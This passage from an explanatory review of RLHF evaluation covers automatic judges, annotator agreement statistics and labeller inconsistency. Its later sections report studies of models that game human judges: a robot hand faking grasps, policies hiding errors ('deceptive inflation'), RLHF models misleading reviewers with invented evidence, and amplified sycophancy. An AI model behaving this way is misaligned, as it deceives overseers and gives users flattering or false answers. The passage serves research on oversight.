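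People agree far less about emotional support. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of about 0.45 between human raters and about 0.40 between their automatic judge and people. However, the human ratings contained many ties, and a measure that handles ties better gave only 0.15 for the judge and people.

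Because human ratings are so unstable here, Huang, Liu and colleagues propose validating judges without them. They check whether judges from different model families agree, whether a finding reappears with other judges, and whether the scores reproduce a known order of older and newer models. They found that scores varied about 15 times as much between judges as between repeated runs of the same judge, which is a good reason to use several judges instead of running one repeatedly. But models trained on similar text can share the same mistake, and checking whether they agree would not reveal it. Huang, Liu and colleagues accept that their checks do not replace a human study using the same rubric.

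### Testing a policy with its own reward model

The reward model used to train a policy is the worst automatic judge of that policy. If it scores confident answers too highly, training makes the policy more confident, and the test then counts the confidence as an improvement. Such a test also can't detect over-optimisation, because the reward model's score keeps rising. Using a second reward model fitted to the same labels is only a partial remedy, because it will have learned any mistakes in those labels.

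*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgements. These must be judgements of the final policy's own outputs, because labels held back from the original comparisons describe older behaviour and can miss whatever the policy later learned to exploit. The tester should therefore have people judge a random sample of new outputs without seeing the reward model's scores. If a developer uses the results to choose between several versions, the winner needs testing on another fresh sample, because luck probably raised its score, as it probably does for the best of 50 models on Arena.

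### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

The automatic judge is still useful when fresh human labels are available. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human labels to estimate the judge's average error and then corrects the judge's results on a much larger sample. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and adapts it to training.

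Suppose an automatic judge passes 60 per cent of 10,000 outputs. On another 500 outputs, drawn in the same way, it also passes 60 per cent, but people pass only 55 per cent. The corrected estimate is:

60% + (55% − 60%) = 55%

Here the 500 human labels alone give the same estimate. If the 500 labelled items had happened to be a little easier, the judge might have passed 62 per cent of them and people 57 per cent. The human labels alone would then give an estimate of 57 per cent, but the corrected estimate would still be 60 − 5, or 55 per cent, because it allows for the easier sample.

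The interval depends on how often the judge and the people disagree, which the five-point difference doesn't reveal. Suppose they disagree on 75 of the 500 outputs, or 15 per cent. The judge wrongly passes 50 and wrongly fails 25, which gives the excess of 25 outputs, or five points. The standard error is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000 + (0.15 − 0.05²) / 500) ≈ 0.018

The first term is the uncertainty in the judge's pass rate, and the second is the uncertainty in the correction. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.5 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 51.5 to 58.5 per cent.

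| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic judge alone, 10,000 outputs | 60% | 59.0–61.0% |
| People alone, 500 outputs | 55% | 50.6–59.4% |
| Both combined | 55% | 51.5–58.5% |

The automatic judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong value, around 60 per cent, and scoring more outputs would only narrow it around that value. The combined estimate is as precise as one from about 780 human labels, so the tester needed about 280 fewer human labels.

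The saving depends on the quality of the judge. If it disagreed with people on only 5 per cent of outputs, always by being too lenient, the margin would shrink to 2.1 points. If it disagreed on 25 per cent, the margin would be 4.5 points, slightly worse than the 4.4 from human labels alone. The tester can avoid that loss by giving the automatic results a weight λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = people's rate on the 500 + λ × (judge's rate on the 10,000 − judge's rate on the 500)

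A weight of 0 means the judge is not used, and a weight of 1 gives the full correction. With 25 per cent disagreement, the best weight is about 0.48, and the margin falls to 3.8 points.

More automatic verdicts can't make up for having few human labels. In the example with 15 per cent disagreement, an unlimited number of automatic verdicts would reduce the margin only from 3.5 points to 3.4. Frankel and colleagues prove that every unbiased estimate of this type has such a limit unless the automatic verdicts track the human labels perfectly. To reduce the margin to two points with 10,000 automatic verdicts, the tester would need about 1,800 human labels, compared with about 2,400 without any automatic verdicts.

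The correction is valid only if the 500 outputs are a random sample of the same kind of outputs as the 10,000 and the judge was not trained on their labels. It also applies to only one version of the policy. After further training, the judge's pass rate may be ten points too high instead of five, so the tester needs new human labels. An overall correction can also be wrong for particular kinds of input. If all the excess passes are medical answers, subtracting five points from each subject's pass rate makes the estimate too low for programming and too high for medicine.

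## How far human labels agree, and why they differ

The correction for an automatic judge treated all 500 human labels as right. But a second person would judge some of those outputs differently, and so might the first person a few days later. How much this harms a test depends on how often the labels differ and why.

### Measuring agreement

The agreement rate between two people can be misleadingly high, because people who nearly always give the same answer will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

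kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if they kept their own mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two people sort 100 outputs into safe and unsafe:

| | Many unsafe outputs | Few unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 45 | 88 |
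| Only the first says safe | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says safe | 5 | 5 |
| Both say unsafe | 45 | 2 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

A high agreement rate can be misleading when a test is meant to find unsafe outputs and few outputs are unsafe. If two people label the same 100 outputs and each calls 93 of them safe, they would agree on 0.93² + 0.07², or 87 per cent, by chance. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, they agree on only two of the 12 outputs that at least one of them calls unsafe.

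*Krippendorff's alpha* is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of labellers, even if some skip items. A negative value means that people disagree more than they would by chance.

For numerical ratings, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. One version measures the reliability of a single person's rating, and another measures the reliability of the average of several people's ratings. If the correlation for a single rating is r, the correlation for the average of k ratings is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Averaging nine people's ratings therefore raises a poor 0.3 to a respectable 0.79, so a reader needs to know which version a study reports.

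### Agreement rates

In 2022, the labellers for InstructGPT agreed with each other on about 73 per cent of comparisons. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's paid labellers about 63 per cent of the time on HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness that the company published the same year.

In four papers from 2026, agreement between human labellers varied widely with the question they were asked. *EUDAIMONIA* reports 88.9 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.76 when people checked chatbot replies for specific violations. In *UDHRBench*, two people sorted answers about human rights into three levels and agreed on 81.9 per cent, but they had also written the questions. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, people recorded what research papers disclose about their labellers and agreed 79.2 per cent of the time, with an alpha of 0.585. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, people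 chose the more persuasive of two arguments and agreed only 56.0 per cent of the time, with an alpha of 0.118.

The same people can agree more on one question than on another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), labellers rated how similar two responses were, and their ratings correlated at 0.69 for form but 0.45 for meaning.

Agreement also depends on who does the labelling. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares labels for 20 texts from each of 14 papers. Crowd workers had an average alpha of 0.199 with the human coders, and language models had 0.329.

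Some studies use a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50 per cent however people answer. With two possible answers, this kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports a value of 0.853 for three experts who agreed 92.6 per cent of the time. Both columns of the table above would score 0.80, so this measure can't show that people disagree about the rare cases.

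### Four causes of disagreement

Low agreement does not necessarily mean that labellers were careless. It has four main causes, which call for different responses:

| Cause | If the same person answers again | If the instructions become clearer | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | They usually correct it | Little changes | Ask again |
| Different readings of the question | They give the same answer | People agree more | Rewrite the question |
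| Different values | They give the same answer | People still disagree | Record both views |
| No real preference | The answer may change | The answer may still change | Offer "tie" and "can't tell" |

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give "helpful" as an example of a word that people read differently. One labeller may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each of them may answer the same way every time, so giving a labeller the same item twice doesn't reveal the problem. A tester has to ask labellers what they were looking for, or define the word and check whether they agree more.

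Slips and missing preferences are harder to tell apart, because both make a person's answers change. But slips also happen on easy items, and the person can usually say which answer was wrong. Someone without a preference has no wrong answer to correct, and may follow the wording or the order. Repeating a pair with the sides swapped helps to detect this, because a person who picks the left side both times has chosen a different response each time.

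### Unstable judgements

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgements in two public datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted two scores as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had given inconsistent scores to exactly the same reply from the same model. One person scored a standard reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They judged that 25 cases showed no real preference, 14 showed a preference formed on the spot, four showed a problem with the task, such as not reading the reply, and one showed a real but unsettled view. Since they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the proportions don't show how often people lack a preference. They also give two overall rates of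 inconsistency for PRISM, 19.9 and 54.9 per cent, at the same similarity threshold. In about half of the inconsistent pairs behind the lower rate, the two replies weren't identical, so some may have deserved different scores.

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so it compared ratings of similar ones. For three pairs that a single researcher had judged equivalent, 16.7 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. The average ratings for these two requests were 80 and 65, so many people may have seen a real difference between them.

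Keeping only the more consistent labellers in PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of the prompts. These labellers rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent ones.

This is weaker evidence of missing preferences than it seems. The test measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, relative to that person's ratings in general. Someone who gives 90 to every prompt about animals would tend to count as more consistent than someone who gives 20 to a question about pest control and 90 to a request for a torture scene, although the second person may have read the prompts more carefully.

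The filter was also drastic, since it removed everyone above the median. Each simulated vote used only five people, so some verdicts would have changed by chance. The appendix reports flips on 17 prompts with the more consistent half and 11 with the less consistent half. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many of these flips are related to consistency. Still, the result shows that what looks like routine data cleaning can change many of the labels.

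Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than the other. They do not want developers to abandon RLHF, and they leave open whether filtering labellers would improve a reward model.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested stability more directly by asking ten people to compare pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT questions, then judge the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9 per cent when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". This fits the view that clear differences produce more stable judgements, although the 58.6 per cent comes from only 29 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 18 points. People could also choose "about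 the same", and switching to that option counted as a change.

### Three psychiatrists

Shared professional training doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health problems. After spending 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising, the psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

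The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's rating ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the quality being rated. By a common standard, anything below 0.40 is poor. For the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.56.

Jafari and colleagues report the most disagreement on suicide and self-harm, although by their own figures it was marginally higher on hallucinations than on suicide. The average deviation on a five-point scale was 0.60 points for responses about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only 0.14 points.

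The lowest correlation was for boundaries, meaning how clearly a response stated the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Rater A gave 170 responses a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, Rater C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

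Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different values and that more training would not have resolved their disagreement. But the rating scale was also ambiguous. Level 2 combined a missing disclaimer with overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, and level 4 combined a clear statement of the chatbot's role with a recommendation to seek professional care. A response that recommends a doctor but has no disclaimer fits half of each description. Rating the disclaimer and the recommendation separately would show how much disagreement remains.

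Some of the low correlations may also have the same cause as the low kappa in the earlier example, which is that the scores varied little. On the two harm scales, where 5 meant no harm, Rater C's scores averaged 4.73 and 4.78, so many were near the top. Jafari and colleagues interpret these high scores as a sign that Rater C saw more harm than the others, but they had defined the scale so that higher scores meant less harm.

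Three raters are enough to show that qualified people can disagree this much, and Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof. Three raters can't show how common each view is among psychiatrists, or whether a fourth would side with Rater A or Rater C, and adding more responses wouldn't change that. All three had also trained in the United States. Each rated every response only once, so the study can't separate differences between the psychiatrists from each one's own inconsistency.

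Agreement was much better in another small study, *What Users Cannot See* (2026), in which two experts rated emotional-support replies. Their kappa was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing the problem, though the 95 per cent intervals are wide, from 0.58 to 0.90 and from 0.39 to 0.85. Raters may agree more easily on what a reply does than on whether it is good enough.

### Noise estimates for public datasets

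Few public datasets include several people's labels for the same item, so researchers often can't calculate agreement. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used a program called Cleanlab to estimate the share of wrong labels instead:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
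| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Cleanlab flags labels that conflict with a trained classifier's predictions. A flagged label is worth rechecking but may be correct, and Pan and colleagues do not describe any human check of the flagged labels.

The two highest figures, for HH-RLHF and SHP, are probably far too high. If 48 per cent of SHP's labels were wrong, they would be little better than chance. Both datasets record which of two responses people preferred, but Pan and colleagues' method scores one response at a time. Their 321,600 items for HH-RLHF are twice the number of pairs in its training set, which suggests that they labelled every preferred response as good and every rejected one as bad. A rejected response from one pair can easily be better than a preferred response from another, so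 even perfect comparisons would look noisy when labelled this way.

The low figures don't prove that the labels are good either. If people regularly make the same mistake, the classifier can learn it and won't flag it.

### What errors do to a test

Suppose people truly prefer the new version of a system in a share p of comparisons, but each answer flips with probability e. The new version then wins the comparisons it should win if they don't flip, and the ones it should lose if they do:

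observed win rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

With e at 0.2, a true win rate of 55 per cent looks like 53 per cent. The lead over 50 per cent shrinks from five points to three, and the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², or about 2.8. The table starts from the 780 comparisons needed without errors:

| Chance of a flip | Same answer when asked twice | A true 55% looks like | Comparisons needed |
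|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 55% | 780 |
| 0.05 | 90.5% | 54.5% | 970 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 54% | 1,220 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 53% | 2,180 |
| 0.3 | 58% | 52% | 4,900 |

Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that an answer is random. A random answer is wrong half the time, so this corresponds to a flip rate of 0.05.

A tester can estimate e, the probability that a person's answer flips, by asking the same person to judge the same items twice. The two answers match if neither flips or both do, which has a probability of (1 − e)² + e². The 68 per cent repeat agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would mean a flip rate of roughly 0.2. This is only approximate because the formula assumes two possible answers, and people there could also answer "about the same".

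Once the tester knows e, they can reverse the formula:

p = (observed win rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

If 780 comparisons give a win rate of 53 per cent with a margin of error of 3.5 points, correcting for a flip rate of 0.2 gives 55 per cent with a margin of 5.8 points. The correction removes the bias caused by flipped labels but doesn't recover the lost precision.

Testers have to estimate the flip rate, e, from the same people answering twice, not from disagreement between people. Suppose 55 per cent of users always prefer the new version, 45 per cent always prefer the old one, and nobody makes mistakes. Two randomly chosen users then agree only 50.5 per cent of the time. A tester who attributed the disagreement to errors would estimate e at 0.45 and wrongly adjust the new version's win rate from 55 per cent to 100.

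The formula also assumes that labelling errors favour neither version. Such errors make the better version's lead look smaller but don't reverse it on average. If many labellers share the same mistake, however, the worse version can win.

### Remedies

Repeating items is a good first step because it shows how stable each person's answers are. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even then, someone who gives the same answer on 14 of 20 repeats has a consistency rate of 70 per cent with a margin of about 20 points, so they might be guessing. Repeats are more useful for estimating how often answers change across a whole group than for ranking its members.

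Check questions have known answers and catch people who aren't paying attention. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, labellers sometimes saw two identical responses, and they gave the top similarity score 46 of 48 times. The same labellers still agreed only moderately about meaning. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, people who had all passed two attention checks agreed on 56.0 per cent of arguments. Passing a check therefore rules out some slips but gives little information about the other three causes of disagreement.

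A tester can also ask again only about suspicious labels. *Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning* (Kapugama, 2025) adds a step to a method in which a person marks up to 20 outputs of a faulty program as right or wrong, and a classifier learns from these labels to judge further outputs. The added step looks for labels that conflict with the others and sends them back to the person. For most of the 552 programs tested, it found more than 67 per cent of the wrong labels. However, a program simulated the person's answers, reversing 5, 10 or 20 per cent of them at random and always answering correctly the second time. The experiment therefore did not cover people who have misunderstood what the program should do, who will repeat their mistakes when asked again.

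Another remedy is to give reliable labellers more weight. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate how often each labeller answers left, right or tie when the correct answer is left, and likewise for the other two. Since nobody knows the correct answers, the program starts by guessing them, estimates each labeller's reliability from the guesses, uses those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats until the results settle.

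Weighting labels by each labeller's accuracy can overturn a majority. Suppose two labellers who are each correct 60 per cent of the time choose response A, and one who is correct 90 per cent of the time chooses response B. If both responses were equally likely to be better beforehand, A has a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036, and B has a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144. The probability that B is better is therefore 0.144 / (0.036 + 0.144), or 80 per cent.

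Huang, Zong and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, where the average reliability was 0.646 and 0.617, compared with 0.33 for guessing among three answers. The share of pairs left out of training as ties rose from 12 per cent to 29 and 32 per cent. The trained models usually improved, but often only modestly. With one training method, for example, the win rate on a benchmark rose from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent for one model and fell from 78.2 to 77.1 per cent for another.

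The method assumes that each pair has one true answer, so a careful person with minority values can look unreliable. One of the datasets also doesn't identify its labellers. Huang, Zong and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as one labeller, although the labels in one position may come from different people.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) avoids penalising minority views by comparing people only with themselves. Everyone judges the same 20 scenarios twice, and those who repeat their own choices more often get more weight. However, someone who consistently misreads the question also gets a high weight.

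If people disagree because of their values, it is better to keep their answers separate than to average them. When Rater A gives a 4 for boundaries and Rater C gives a 2, the average is 3, which on that scale means a partial disclaimer in a slightly too directive response. Neither psychiatrist judged the response that way. Jafari and colleagues recommend checking agreement on each quality before combining scores, and asking experts to state their approach before they start rating so that it can be stored with each rating. They also suggest that, when the system is in use, a person should review the kinds of response that raters disagree about most.

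Developers can preserve disagreement between judges by storing a three-to-two vote as (0.6, 0.4) instead of (1, 0) when training a reward model, and by reporting the win rate for each group of judges as well as the overall figure when testing. They still have to choose how the chatbot should behave when the groups want different things, but they can see whose preference that choice overrides.

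## When human judges are consistently wrong

In 2017, a simulated robot hand that was learning to grasp an object from human comparisons moved between the camera and the object instead. It appeared on screen to be grasping the object, so the labellers rewarded it. Additional labellers would probably have made the same mistake, because they would all have seen the same flat picture. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

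Training rewards what looks right to the judge. If the judge can't tell a real success from an apparent one, both earn the same reward, and the policy will tend towards whichever is easier to produce. Missing information therefore adds errors to the labels and gives the policy an incentive to exploit what the judge can't see.

The white lines worked because someone had noticed the fault and the missing information was easy to supply. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) classes a judge's restricted view as a problem that better methods can address. It classes two other problems as fundamental to RLHF: some tasks are too hard for people to judge, and people can be misled.

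### Judges who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe a judge who sees an observation o and has to guess what happened. To this judge, the behaviour appears to be worth:

apparent value = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

The sum runs over every possible course of events s. G(s) is the true total reward of s, and B(s | o) is the probability the judge assigns to s after seeing o. If a given course of events always looks the same to the judge, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest average apparent value.

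In their example, an assistant installs two programs and the judge reads only the log. The first installation always works and earns 1 point. The second works half the time and earns 10 more when it does. A failure loses 5 points, or 6 if the assistant hides the error. When the log contains nothing about the second program, the judge thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure (total −5) or never tried (total 1), and so values the run at the average, −2.

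| Policy | Success | Failure: true value | Failure: apparent value | True average | Apparent average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 11 | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hides errors | 11 | −5 | −2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors, even though the judge suspects a hidden failure half the time. Training would stop selecting it only if the judge suspected a hidden failure more than five times in six. Lang and colleagues call such hiding *deceptive inflation*.

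Too much suspicion from the judge causes a different fault, *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up true value to look better to the judge. Suppose the second installation works only one time in ten, and the judge is 90 per cent sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping after the first program is best, with a true value of 1, but the judge values it at −4.4. Trying the second installation openly has a true and apparent value of −2.5, so training selects that instead. Lang and colleagues prove that whenever training selects a worse policy over the best one because it appears better, the worse policy shows at least one of the two faults.

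A researcher who knows how the judge interprets each observation can build that into the reward model. This led to the best policy in three of four small tests, while the standard method never found it. In practice nobody knows a judge's beliefs that precisely, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements based on a partial view with a few expensive ones based on everything that happened.

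### Judging answers before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. The researchers knew the correct answers, but the judges didn't, nor did they know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, after seeing the model's choice and its argument. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. The reading model was trained with one of two reward models, one learned from people's judgements of similar answers and the other from general votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena).

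| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

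Carelessness doesn't explain the change. The error rate rose for 71 to 90 per cent of judges, depending on the setting. The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. After training, the model's wrong arguments were more consistent and their evidence more convincing, though some of it was invented. Its wrong programs were harder to read, but often passed the few tests the judges wrote.

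When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct, its accuracy improved and the acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

These effects may be larger or smaller in other settings. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so judges with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. The reward for programming came from a rule instead of people, and a program had to pass the two easiest tests for its problem to earn it. The rule imitated how students checked programs in a pilot study, and its results correlated with theirs at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people. The models were also small, with seven billion parameters.

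### Length, confidence and flattery

Longer answers tend to win votes. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) added the difference in length between answers to the Bradley-Terry model and fitted it to about 12,000 votes on answers from models with web search. The length coefficient was 0.334, so one extra unit of length on their standardised scale would raise the win rate of an otherwise equal answer from 50 to 58 per cent. For simple factual questions, the coefficient was less than half as large.

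Answers with more citations also did better, and irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large a gain as supporting ones (0.273 against 0.285). But these are correlations, and other judges seem to check more carefully. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that people marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, and preferred fewer citations overall. Length still changed the win rate by 21.4 percentage points in that study.

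Preferring longer answers can be reasonable, since they may contain more useful information. To test features like length separately from content, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to add padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as possible. On average, these features correlated slightly negatively with people's preferences (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's (0.36). Language models acting as judges chose the flattering version 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Some of what looks like human bias in a reward model may therefore be a shortcut that the model learned from patterns in the labels. For example, in a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained a list, it was labelled the better one 65.5 per cent of the time.

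People have trouble recognizing when a model's confidence is unwarranted. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people who read a model's explanations of its multiple-choice answers generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. Casper and colleagues warn that RLHF can reinforce this problem, because people may give better feedback to answers that sound confident, even when they are wrong.

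The evidence on flattery is more mixed. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated flattering responses 9 per cent higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the flattering one. Participants were more likely to say the flattering chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

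These people judged replies addressed to them, whereas the judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study read replies to opinions that weren't theirs. That may explain why only the first group preferred flattery. It would also fit a conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) that judges favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, as on Arena.

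In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, the version told to put accuracy before agreement ended up right 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the version without special instructions and 8.7 per cent for the most flattering version. In a separate study, 200 people discussed policy questions with these versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version lower than the version without special instructions, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust.

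This doesn't show that people prefer false answers, because the policy questions had no correct answer and people may have rated the accurate version lower for its tone. They also didn't rate the more flattering version higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already agreed with users most of the time.

Even a mild preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. Suppose that 60 per cent of the time, labellers choose an answer that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. In the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.405β), where β is how strongly training optimises for the reward. A policy that agreed 20 per cent of the time at the start would agree 27 per cent of the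 time with β at 1, 65 per cent with β at 5, and 94 per cent with β at 10.

Shapira and colleagues found that, on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts containing a false belief, public reward models gave a higher average score to answers that agreed with the belief than to answers that didn't. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on these prompts and reduced it on the others. They propose lowering the reward for answers that agree with false beliefs by just enough to stop training from making such answers more common. They haven't tested this penalty in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect such answers.

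### When the network knows more than the judge

Networks now outperform their human judges in parts of mathematics and medical diagnosis. In these areas, a test that uses human answers as the reference counts some of the networks' correct answers as errors.

Suppose doctors choose correctly between two diagnoses 80 per cent of the time, a network does so 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

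0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

A network that always answered correctly would score 80 per cent on this test, while one that copied all the doctors' answers, including their mistakes, would score 100 per cent.

Human judgement remains a valid reference when the question is what people want, such as which of two explanations a patient finds clearer. On a question of fact, it measures only whether people accept the answer. That is still useful if people can check answers they couldn't have found themselves, so its usefulness depends largely on whether help makes them better at checking.

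### More time, tools and critiques

Giving judges more time is a weak remedy on its own. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people missed over half the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with no time limit. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the time people spent checking claims barely correlated with their accuracy (0.099). But people may have spent longer on harder claims, so this doesn't show that extra time is useless.

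In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested tools and written arguments. In one study, people researched a model's answers online, some with guidance from the model. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even the wrong ones.

In the other study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a model that was right 75 per cent of the time. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. The result is still useful to a tester whose main aim is to find errors.

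Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study in which people helped by a model did better than either the people or the model alone. They suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. If someone knows 20 per cent of the answers and the model is right 75 per cent of the time on every kind of question, that person will get 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80 per cent, right without any ability to spot the model's mistakes. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, the gain over the model alone shrinks from five points to one.

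The kind of help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone.

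Critiques from another model could point out errors that people miss, but a persuasive critic can also mislead people. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that few studies of such assistance had tested it on subtle, misleading errors. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), methods for helping people supervise stronger models have progressed in limited settings, but there is no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

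### Experts and independent checks

Expert judges seem less swayed by surface features. In *SciArena* (2025), which compares answers to questions about scientific literature, the coefficient for length was 0.141, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 on three general platforms. The judges also preferred citations that supported the claims. Some of the difference may come from the questions rather than the judges. Expertise also doesn't guarantee agreement, as the three psychiatrists showed.

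Some tasks exceed the knowledge of any one expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using *complementary labels*, which state that a particular answer is wrong without saying which is right. A heart specialist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. Suppose there are four possible diagnoses, and experts correctly rule out one wrong diagnosis per case, chosen at random. When a network is wrong, it will pick the excluded diagnosis a third of the time. If it picks the excluded diagnosis in 10 per cent of all cases, it is wrong in about 30 per cent and right in about 70. This method estimates accuracy without a complete diagnosis, provided the experts are right about what they exclude.

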